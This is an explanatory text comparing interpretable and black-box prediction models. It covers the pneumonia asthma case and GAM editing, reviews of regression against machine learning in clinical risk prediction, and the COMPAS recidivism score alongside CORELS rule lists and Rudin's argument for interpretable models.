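Taking the variables in strict rotation prevents one strong variable from absorbing all of a pattern it shares with others. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which also gave error bars for each curve. The final pneumonia model had one term for each of the 46 variables and one for each of 10 pairs of variables, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

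### Accuracy on pneumonia and readmission

Caruana and colleagues kept the 1997 division into training and test patients. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Those data had 3,956 variables, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The AUCs were as follows:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
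|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

For pneumonia, the additive model with pairs did better than the random forest and about as well as the old neural network, if the network's lead over regression was 0.02. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, repeated the pneumonia comparison on five new random splits of the data. An explainable boosting machine without pairs averaged 0.853, the random forest 0.845 and logistic regression 0.837. The random forest was ahead, however, on one set of intensive-care records.

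The regression did worse partly because of how the researchers prepared its data. Medical experts had divided each continuous variable into ranges, such as ages 69 to 72, and the regression used only these ranges. When the additive model with pairs had to use them too, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its 0.014 lead over the regression. This supports Wyatt and Altman's earlier complaint about cut-offs, and it suggests that simply letting the regression use curves would have closed most of the gap.

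The readmission model is much harder to read because it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest reading it one patient at a time, with the terms sorted by their contribution. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, and the six largest terms were all for drugs that suggested aggressive cancer treatment. Together they added about 1.5 to the score, enough to multiply the odds of readmission by more than four. But going from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes almost 5 points, so the six terms give a useful impression of the patient but account for less than a third of the increase.

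### What the asthma rule proves

The pneumonia case is weak evidence that accuracy requires giving up interpretability. The 1997 models were almost equally good at finding low-risk patients, and a readable model later matched the network. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains are valuable for such a common disease. With the cut-off they chose, the network would have recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a similar reduction in admissions across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so the estimate depends on the same assumption about home treatment that the asthma patients contradict.

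The fault was in the data, so it could affect every kind of model. The rule learner, the regression and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers risk, even though they were interpretable. Someone could also have found the problem in the network by switching asthma on and off in its inputs, as in an individual conditional expectation plot. The predicted risk would probably have fallen when asthma was switched on. Doing this for all 46 variables is practical, though a problem confined to a particular combination of variables would be easier to miss. The clearest advantage of the interpretable models was that they were easy to correct, whereas the network had no single weight for asthma to change.

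Finding the problem also took a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous and who read the rules. The rule-based models in the 1997 study averaged 204 rules each. In the later additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. No one on the original project had noticed either pattern, although it had interpretable models too. A mistake that looks medically reasonable is even harder to catch, as with the liver enzymes in Breiman's second example.

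Reading the curves can also uncover errors in the records. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

### Editing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. For the 86-year-old man, setting the term to zero raises his predicted risk from 28% to 34%, and changing it from −0.30 to +0.30 raises the risk to 41%. No one can tell from the data which figure is right, because the data include no asthma patients treated at home. Setting the term to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference, and any positive value is an expert's guess.

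It is safer to keep asthma in the model during training and edit its term afterwards than to remove asthma from the data and retrain. If asthma were removed, related variables such as wheezing and chronic lung disease could absorb part of the misleading pattern, where it would be harder to see. Chang and colleagues warn of the same effect with race, which a model can pick up through postal codes. Even if asthma is kept during training, some of the pattern may remain in the related terms. For example, one of the 46 variables is the number of diseases a patient has, which includes asthma.

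Treatment probably affects many of the other curves too, since doctors do more for patients who look sicker. In intensive-care data, Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death dipped when systolic blood pressure passed 175, 200 and 225. They suggest that doctors begin more aggressive treatment at these levels. Redrawing curves one at a time can't correct such effects throughout a model. Editing the asthma term is a reasonable precaution because it makes the model more likely to recommend admission, but the model still predicts deaths in hospital rather than the risk at home. Predicting the risk at home would require records of patients treated in each setting and the reasons that setting was chosen.

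### Doubts about readability

Reading a curve as a fact about patients assumes that another good method would produce a similar curve. Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, tested this by fitting additive models to ten data sets in several ways. When they used records of criminal defendants in Florida, race affected the risk of reoffending predicted by the usual explainable boosting machine. Race had almost no effect in a variant that always picked the most useful variable next, instead of taking them in rotation, but a strong effect in a model with smooth curves, called *splines*. All three models had AUCs between 0.743 and 0.745, so accuracy was not a reason to prefer any of them.

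The researchers then measured how well each method recovers known curves. They kept the real patients' variables but simulated the outcomes from five different sets of curves. For each data set, they scored the methods from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) and recorded each method's lowest score over the five simulations. On the pneumonia variables, splines scored 4, the explainable boosting machine scored 40, and a method that favours flat stretches with occasional jumps scored 64. With the real outcomes, all three had an AUC of 0.852 or 0.853.

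In these simulations, the tree-based methods produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175 even when the true curve was smooth, so the blood-pressure dips that the researchers attributed to treatment may come partly from the fitting method. The same caution applies to the pneumonia model, in which the risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested retirement as a possible reason for the jump at 67, but they also listed overfitting and correlation with other variables as possible causes of such details.

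Pair terms are even harder to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their contours are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot compare them with existing knowledge. Koike's alternative limits each pair term to a single hill or valley, which may be stretched or lopsided. It replaces all the separate curves and heat maps with 15 such terms. In a three-term version for Titanic passengers, for example, one hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class.

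Koike compared the 15-term model with explainable boosting machines on six data sets. For hourly bicycle rentals, the 15-term model's typical error was 66, against 100 for a boosting machine without pairs and 49 for one with them. For house prices, its error was 27% larger than that of the boosting machine with pairs. On survey data about diabetes, its AUC was 0.824, against 0.831 for the boosting machine with pairs and 0.825 for plain logistic regression. Simpler shapes reduced accuracy somewhat on most of these data sets, so a trade-off can exist between two interpretable models even where a black box has no advantage. Koike judged the plots by eye and did not test whether people find more mistakes with them.

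## Clinical risk prediction: regression against machine learning

Beyond the pneumonia studies, researchers have compared logistic regression with more flexible methods for many other clinical outcomes, from premature birth to death after heart procedures, and reviewers have pooled the results. They usually call the flexible methods "machine learning", meaning methods that find curves and combinations of variables without anyone specifying them in advance. The term covers random forests and neural networks but also single decision trees, so not every machine learning method is a black box.

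### Seventy-one studies and 282 comparisons

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, reviewed 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both approaches on the same problem. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 variables. Single trees, random forests and neural networks were the most common alternatives to regression, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer.

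Fifty-eight studies reported AUCs in enough detail to give 282 comparisons. The reviewers rated a comparison as being at low risk of bias only if they could answer no to all of these questions:

- Was the validation biased or unclear?
- Did the researchers use the data to select variables for one method but not the other?
- Did they prepare continuous variables, such as age, differently for the two methods?
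- Did the two methods have different variables to choose from?
- Did only one method get a correction for unequal numbers of patients with and without the outcome?

A study that described its methods too vaguely therefore counted as high-risk.

The reviewers measured differences in logit(AUC), the natural logarithm of AUC / (1 − AUC). This scale has no upper limit and gives more weight to a gain from 0.95 to 0.97 than to one from 0.70 to 0.72. The average difference between machine learning and regression was 0.00 in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, but machine learning was ahead by 0.34 in the 137 at high risk. For a regression with an AUC of 0.75, the logit is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. Adding 0.34 gives 1.44, which corresponds to an AUC of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.44)), or about 0.81, a gain of about 0.06.

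The average difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.18, so for a regression with an AUC of 0.75, the results are compatible with a machine-learning AUC anywhere between about 0.72 and 0.78. The average also includes single trees, which did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so black boxes alone may have done slightly better than regression.

### How faulty validation creates a gap

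In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or possibly biased. A common fault was to choose a model's settings or variables using all the patients, including those meant for testing. This tends to favour flexible methods because they have more settings to choose. For a neural network, the analyst must choose the number of hidden units and when to stop training, choices that ordinary logistic regression doesn't require.

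Suppose researchers test 20 versions of a network on 500 patients, 100 of whom die, and every version has a true AUC of 0.75. In a test of this size, chance typically moves the measured AUC up or down by about 0.03. If the errors of the 20 versions were independent, the best version would score about 0.81 on average. If the researchers then compared that score with the 0.75 of a regression they ran once, the gap of 0.06 would come entirely from selecting the best of 20 scores. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the versions are tested on the same patients and share some of their errors. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the settings within the training data and using the test patients only once.

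This mechanism could explain the whole difference between the two groups of comparisons, but the review does not prove this. The two groups came largely from different studies, with different diseases and variables, and machine learning may have had a real advantage in some of the high-risk comparisons. Christodoulou and colleagues did not examine which features of a study affected the gap, and they suggest that future research vary the conditions on the same data sets.

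They looked at 23 comparisons with more than 100 variables, where supporters of machine learning expect it to do best. All 23 were at high risk of bias, but the median difference in AUC was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression.

### Pooled results since 2025

*Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies. The average AUC was 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for the best machine-learning model in each study. The difference in logit(AUC) was 0.13, enough to raise an AUC from 0.75 to 0.77. Its confidence interval, from −0.11 to 0.37, includes both a small loss from using machine learning and a gain as large as the one in the 2019 comparisons at high risk of bias. The full review covered 28 studies, three quarters of which were at high risk of bias.

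For heart patients the gaps were larger. Nayebirad and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods*, reviewed 59 studies of patients who had undergone a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries. They pooled AUCs from the studies that reported both a machine-learning model and either a regression or an established risk score:

| Outcome | Machine learning | Regression or risk score |
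|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Death after a year or more | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the reviewers' conclusion that the two approaches were comparable is too strong. Machine learning was ahead on all five outcomes, and the comparisons for kidney injury and cardiac events rested on only four studies each. The significance test also treated the two averages as if they came from unrelated groups of patients, although each study had supplied both figures. A test that used this pairing would have had a better chance of detecting a real difference.

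There are also reasons to distrust machine learning's lead. The reviewers picked the best machine-learning model from each study. Between 69% and 93% of the studies, depending on the outcome, were at high risk of bias. The regression models often used fewer variables. For long-term deaths, machine learning led by 0.06 when the variables differed but by only 0.03 when they were similar. The lead did not shrink for short-term deaths or kidney injury, however, so unequal variables cannot fully explain it.

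The largest of these reviews found smaller differences. Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, examined 90 studies of premature birth, low birth weight for the length of pregnancy, and stillbirth. In the 48 that reported AUCs for both approaches, the best machine-learning model typically beat the best regression by 0.01 for the first two outcomes and by 0.02 for stillbirth. Only the stillbirth difference was significant. A separate analysis, which weighted the studies of premature birth by their precision, found a significant lead of 0.03 for machine learning, though results varied greatly between studies.

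Zhang and colleagues rated every study's evaluation as at high risk of bias and found no improvement in quality since 2022. Some models used information that is unavailable at the time of prediction, such as the baby's birth weight. A model that uses birth weight to predict premature birth can have an excellent AUC, but it can't be used during pregnancy.

*Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches for predicting obstructive coronary artery disease* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear advantage for machine learning, averaging 0.09 in AUC across 12 studies with 89,143 patients, but this does not show that machine learning beats regression. The "traditional approaches" were established risk scores in 11 of the studies and expert readers in the other. In two studies, the winning "machine learning" model was itself a logistic regression. Whatever method is used,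 a new model fitted to patients similar to those it is tested on will often beat a score developed elsewhere with fewer variables.

Guo and colleagues also averaged each method's AUC over all the studies that used it, and found 0.78 for logistic regression and 0.81 for random forests. These averages reflect differences between patients as well as between methods. *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) instead reports regression ahead of random forests, and neural networks ahead of both.

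### Eight data sets from one hospital

A direct comparison on the same patients avoids this problem. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction on real-world hospital datasets*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight sets of records from a hospital in Jining, China. They divided the patients into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated until they had tested it on every part. They repeated this ten times with new divisions. For the regression and the tree-based models, they chose the settings using only the training data, which avoids the fault described above.

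Two models did best overall. CatBoost is a version of *boosted trees*, which add up many small trees as the explainable boosting machine does, but let each tree combine several variables. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a large network that its developers trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables. The AUCs were as follows:

| Outcome | Patients | Variables | Logistic regression | TabPFN |
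|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 17 | 0.831 | 0.887 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 16 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Repeat fracture, from body mass and metabolic measures | 1,741 | 14 | lower | 0.846 |
| Repeat fracture, from bone metabolism | 1,730 | 8 | lower | 0.842 |
| Adenomyosis, a disorder of the womb | 1,192 | 27 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
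| Fungal lung infection with influenza | 340 | 54 | lower | 0.911 |
| Kidney injury in intensive care | 741 | 61 | lower | 0.871 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 86 | 0.693 | 0.777 |

For the entries marked "lower" in the table, Wu and colleagues show regression's AUC only in a graph, but its difference from TabPFN's was significant in their tests. Regression tied with TabPFN on one data set and did worse on seven. It also tied with CatBoost twice, with AUCs of about 0.785 for stroke predicted from heart ultrasound and 0.887 for adenomyosis. The gap of 0.084 for blood clots is large for this literature.

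The significance tests make these results look more certain than they are, because they treat the 50 test results for each model as independent evidence, although dividing the same data repeatedly adds no new patients. All the records also came from one hospital. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why plain logistic regression did worse in seven of eight comparisons, so the results are good evidence that it sometimes loses accuracy.

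This result is much weaker evidence that opacity improves accuracy, because four other neural networks designed for tables did badly. On the first stroke data, one of them, TabNet, had an AUC of 0.350, worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues ran these four with standard settings, but tuning them on two of the data sets did not change the overall order.

### Whether regression had a fair chance

Critics of these comparisons often object that the regression was poorly set up. A regression can include curves and combinations of variables if the analyst adds them. Of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review, only seven checked whether a variable needed a curve, and 63 did not mention combinations of variables. Twenty cut continuous variables into ranges, as the pneumonia researchers did. Wu and colleagues tuned their regression by varying a penalty that shrinks the weights, but still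 modelled each numerical variable with a straight line.

Straight-line regression is only one kind of interpretable model. In the pneumonia data, an additive model with readable curves did as well as the black boxes. Wu and colleagues did not test an additive model, so their gaps show how much accuracy is lost by using straight lines, but not how much of it another interpretable model could recover.

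The same objection applies to *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026), which compared TabPFN with twelve established methods on twelve tasks, most of them about cancer, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, but most of the differences were within 0.02. The best established method was a form of boosted trees on eleven tasks and a random forest on the twelfth. Logistic regression was never the best, so these small differences do not show that it came equally close to TabPFN.

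Shaktah and colleagues replaced every missing number with −9, which put regression at a disadvantage. A tree can separate the patients with a missing value from the rest with one split at zero. A regression has only one weight for the variable, so it must treat −9 as a real measurement. Suppose the weight for albumin, whose normal level is about 4 grams per decilitre, is −0.8. A patient with a normal level gets −3.2 points, and a patient whose level nobody measured gets +7.2, a higher score than any real albumin level could give. Training would avoid such scores by shrinking the weight, but the model would then lose much of the information albumin gives about the other patients. Adding a yes-or-no variable for "not measured" would solve the problem and keep the model readable.

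Doctors often reduce a patient's record to a short list of meaningful variables before the comparison starts. This can also favour regression, because it removes detail in which a more flexible method might have found something new. Nayebirad and colleagues cite a study by Mortazavi and others suggesting that machine learning improves predictions only if its variables preserve the original information. So even if machine learning only matches regression on a dozen hand-picked variables, it could still predict better from the full record.

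### How much data flexible models need

A common guideline is to have at least ten events per variable, where an event is a patient in the smaller of the two outcome groups. With 20 variables and a death rate of 20%, that means 200 deaths and 1,000 patients. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many events per variable as regression to perform stably. Applied to the guideline, that would mean more than 4,000 deaths and 20,000 patients. The median in Christodoulou and colleagues' review was eight events per variable, which by this guideline is too few even for regression.

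A model fitted to too little data is unstable. Refitting it to another sample of the same size can give the same patient a very different risk, even if the AUC barely changes. This affects regression too, and Hu and colleagues cite a review in which 73% of regression models used fewer patients than recommended. But the performance of flexible methods seems to vary more between studies. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy in patients with acute ischemic stroke* (2025) reviewed models that predict when removing a clot will fail to help a stroke patient. Regression models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.87, while machine-learning models had a similar average but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. The higher AUCs may reflect small samples as much as good models.

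A machine learning model can need more data than regression to be stable and still predict better on a small data set. On Wu and colleagues' smallest data set, with about seven events per variable, a random forest scored 0.880 and regression 0.831. Pretraining further weakens the rule that regression does better on small data, because a model such as TabPFN applies patterns it learned from artificial tables to the new data.

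That advantage seems to fade as records grow larger and more complicated. Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, found that pretrained models did well with few patients but worse with many variables of different kinds and rare outcomes. Similarly, in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a newer version of TabPFN scored higher than boosted trees on a diabetes data set (0.842 against 0.828) but lower on MIMIC, a large database of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819).

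### What the AUC leaves out

Nearly all these comparisons rely on the AUC, which does not measure calibration. Fifty-six of the 71 studies in the 2019 review did not discuss calibration, and none of the obesity studies assessed it. When few patients have the outcome, some researchers discard patients without it until the groups are equal, which damages calibration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the researchers keep all 100 but only 100 of the 900 survivors. The odds of death in the training data are now nine times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 50%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, may hardly change. Christodoulou and colleagues consider discarding patients in this way unacceptable for predicting risk, but 17 of the 90 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review did it.

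Wu and colleagues reported the *Brier score*, which depends partly on calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, so lower is better. Regression and TabPFN both scored 0.192 for predicting stroke from heart ultrasound, while for adenomyosis TabPFN scored 0.124 and regression 0.134. The score also rewards good ranking, so a lower value does not prove better calibration. If half of all patients have a disease, predicting 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but scores a poor 0.25.

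Calibration is hard to judge on real patients because their true risks are unknown. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating patients with known risks. It compares three pretrained models, including a recent TabPFN, with three forms of logistic regression, and reaches the conclusion given in its title. Earlier clinical studies found TabPFN well calibrated in some settings but less so for rare outcomes.

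Poor calibration matters most when a doctor has to act on the prediction. *Decision curve analysis* measures its effect by adding a point for each patient a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracting a penalty for each one it selects needlessly. The penalty depends on the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If a doctor would treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%, nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one.

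Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a complication, and a well-calibrated model gives 300 patients a risk of 10% or more. Of these, 70 will have the complication and 230 will not, so the net benefit is 70 − 230/9, or about 44 useful treatments per 1,000 patients. If every prediction is halved, only patients with a true risk of at least 20% still reach the doctor's 10% threshold. If there are 100 of them and 35 will have the complication, the net benefit falls to 35 − 65/9, or about 28, while the AUC stays the same. A lead of 0.02 in AUC could easily be worth less than this loss, but only one of the 71 studies in the 2019 review did such an analysis.

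The choice of threshold can also make a model look useless. At the threshold Wu and colleagues used for blood clots, regression identified 0.3% of the patients with clots and TabPFN identified 8%. They say this threshold best balances missed cases against false alarms, but a model with an AUC of 0.693 must have a much better threshold. The figures look more like those from a 50% threshold, since few patients would have a predicted risk that high when only 21% have a clot. In their decision curve analysis, regression and CatBoost were good choices at low thresholds, as in screening, while TabPFN and CatBoost did best at intermediate ones.

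Most comparisons also test a model only on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Seven of the 71 studies in the 2019 review tested their models on separate patients, usually from a later period, and 11 of the 90 perinatal studies did something similar. The limited evidence from outside tests is mixed. Nayebirad and colleagues describe an independent test of PRAISE, a machine-learning score for heart patients. PRAISE overestimated the risk of death within a year and had an AUC of 0.75, against 0.81 for the older GRACE score. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak after gastric cancer surgery* (2026) found a higher average AUC for machine learning (0.846) than for regression (0.775) among models tested on outside patients. However, the first figure comes from only two studies and the second from four others, so the gap may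 reflect differences between the patients as much as between the models.

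## Reoffending scores: COMPAS and short rule lists

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the best-known black boxes, though it is neither a neural network nor a random forest. American courts and prisons widely use this commercial system to score how likely a person is to commit another crime. According to *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), judges and parole boards have relied more and more on such scores over the past decade when setting sentences or considering early release.

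### A simple formula kept secret

COMPAS dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly called Northpointe. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses inputs from 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail. It gives separate scores for violent crime and for crime in general, each from 1 to 10, where 1–4 means low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

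The company has published the outline of its formula, and *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces it. The violence score is a weighted sum of five quantities. Two are the defendant's current age and age at first arrest, and the score falls as either rises. The other three are subscales summarising answers about past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and work and education. By Rudin and colleagues' count, each score depends on 26 answers and the two ages, far fewer than 137 items.

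Anyone with the weights could calculate the score by hand, but the company treats the weights and the way answers combine into subscales as trade secrets. In Burrell's terms, this is opacity through secrecy rather than complexity. Cynthia Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as an interpretable model if the company published it.

### The case of Glenn Rodríguez

*Code of Silence* (2017), an article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler in Washington Monthly, shows how this secrecy can affect a prisoner. Glenn Rodríguez had been in prison in New York since he was 16 and had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, a measure included in New York's version.

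Rodríguez found that an official had answered yes to question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" He could see the wrong answer but not how much it affected his score, because the weights were secret. To find out, he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One had the same answers except for question 19. Another had that answer changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

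This persuaded a prison official to write that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. Rodríguez went back to the board with the old score in January 2017 and won parole anyway. Publishing the weights would have let him prove the effect of the error in minutes, though it would not have made the prison rerun the assessment.

Such errors are probably common. If each of 137 answers had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake, and about 25% would contain at least one among the 28 items behind a single score.

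### COMPAS against two variables and against lay people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler methods, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had published in 2016. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 65.4% of cases. A logistic regression on seven variables, including age, sex and criminal record, was correct in 66.6% of cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019), and the difference was not significant. A regression on just age and the number of past convictions also did slightly better than COMPAS, according to Chicago Booth.

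Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each and predict whether they would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, which many readers took as proof that COMPAS was little better than amateur guesses. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the experiment made the task unusually easy. COMPAS was significantly more accurate even though the descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk and participants learned after every answer whether they were right.

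Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and found similar accuracy, with 64% for participants who received feedback, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. In one of the harder conditions they added, participants predicted violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested. Their accuracy was 83% with feedback and 60% without, against 89% for both COMPAS and the regression. Predicting that nobody will be rearrested also gives 89%, so ranking defendants by risk is a better test here.

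Lin and colleagues tested how well people could rank offenders by risk, using records from another state, where 9% of offenders returned to prison. Participants saw 15 facts about each person and got no feedback. The half they considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an established checklist, and 80% for a logistic regression. Formulas therefore seem clearly better than unaided lay judgement under realistic conditions, but anyone could read the logistic regression, which did best in this test.

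### A list of three rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a model that needs no arithmetic at all. A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements in which the first statement that applies determines the prediction. Their program, CORELS, trained on 6,907 Broward County records in ten runs, each with a different tenth held out for testing. In seven runs it produced this list or one very similar:

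1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In the other three runs, the list had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Across the ten runs, the lists were right in 66.5% of held-out cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right in 54% of cases. Angelino and colleagues also found that random forests did no better than the lists. This result is more relevant to the supposed trade-off than the COMPAS comparison, because a forest really is too complex to read.

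To get a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, the researchers counted every score of 5 or more as a yes, so the comparison leaves out the difference between a 5 and a 10. A court can't use this rule list to rank defendants by risk. Like a small decision tree, the rules also have abrupt cut-offs, so a man with no record goes from high risk to low risk on his 21st birthday.

A readable model can still make unfair predictions. ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The CORELS lists produced similar differences without using race. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6), so rules about age and past crimes affected them more. With a rule list, critics can see which rules cause the differences and argue about whether to keep them.

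### Proving that a rule list is optimal

Most programs that build trees or rule lists choose the best next step without looking ahead, so a better list may exist. CORELS instead finds the list with the lowest value of

objective = share of training cases misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules.

The penalty means a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of cases. The program chose from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These conditions can form nearly 25 billion different lists of five rules.

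CORELS avoids checking them all with *branch and bound*. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest objective that any list with the same opening rules could reach. It can do this because later rules cannot change a prediction an earlier rule has made, so the errors of the opening rules are permanent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data cover 1,000 people and the best list so far has three rules and 330 errors. Its objective is 0.330 + 0.015 = 0.345. CORELS then considers a different opening, whose two rules apply to 800 people and misclassify 340 of them. The objective of any list with that opening is at least 0.340 + 0.010 = 0.350, even if further rules classify the remaining 200 people perfectly without adding to the penalty. Because this is above 0.345, CORELS can discard every list that begins this way, including about 1.7 million lists of up to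 five rules, without examining any of them. Once it has examined or discarded every possible opening, the best list it has found must be optimal.

Other shortcuts make the search faster. CORELS drops any rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of cases, because such a rule could not correct enough errors to justify its penalty. If two openings contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the better one. It also counts the errors that are unavoidable when people with identical characteristics have different outcomes. Together, these shortcuts let it solve the Broward County problem in less than a minute.

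The proof covers only the training data, the conditions supplied and the chosen penalty. It does not show that the list is the best for new defendants or the only good one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends the search to find every rule list that does almost as well as the best. These lists make up the *Rashomon set* for this kind of model.

### How a surrogate model can mislead

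ProPublica's journalists could not see the COMPAS weights, so they built a *surrogate model*, a simple model trained to imitate a black box's outputs. They fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores of Broward County defendants, using race, age, criminal history and other variables. Race had a large weight even with age and criminal history in the model, which the journalists took as evidence that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

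A surrogate can match every output it has seen and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a secret score depends only on age and is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. The available data contain people from group A aged 20 and 40, and people from group B aged 30. An analyst who assumes that age has a straight-line effect gets this surrogate:

score = 14 − 0.3 × age, minus 1 for members of group B

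| Person | Secret score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Group A, aged 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Group B, aged 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Group A, aged 30 (not in the data) | 4 | 5 |

The surrogate fits the available data perfectly, but it wrongly implies that people in group A get an extra point because of their group. The group term only makes up for the curved effect of age that the surrogate leaves out. Scoring a 30-year-old from group A would expose the mistake, but the data include no such person.

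Rudin and colleagues argued that something similar had happened with COMPAS. They plotted defendants' raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. These points formed a curve, not the straight line that the published outline implies. Each extra year of age lowered the violence score by about 0.2 for people under 22 but by only 0.025 for those over 48. ProPublica's data also sort defendants into three broad age bands, and a regression on those would miss much of the curve too.

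After subtracting the age curve, the researchers tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race as an input. For the general score, a random forest had a typical error of 0.524 with race and 0.533 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This analysis is a good reason to distrust ProPublica's regression, but it also reconstructs COMPAS from the outside. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the company could confirm their account. The analysis doesn't affect ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates, which came from comparing scores with outcomes rather than from a surrogate model.

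### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, uses COMPAS as a main example in a broader argument:

1. Greater accuracy does not necessarily require a black box. On tabular data with meaningful variables, readable models often predict about as well.
2. A separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it.
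3. In high-stakes decisions, a wrong explanation can hide errors that cost people their freedom or health.
4. People should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

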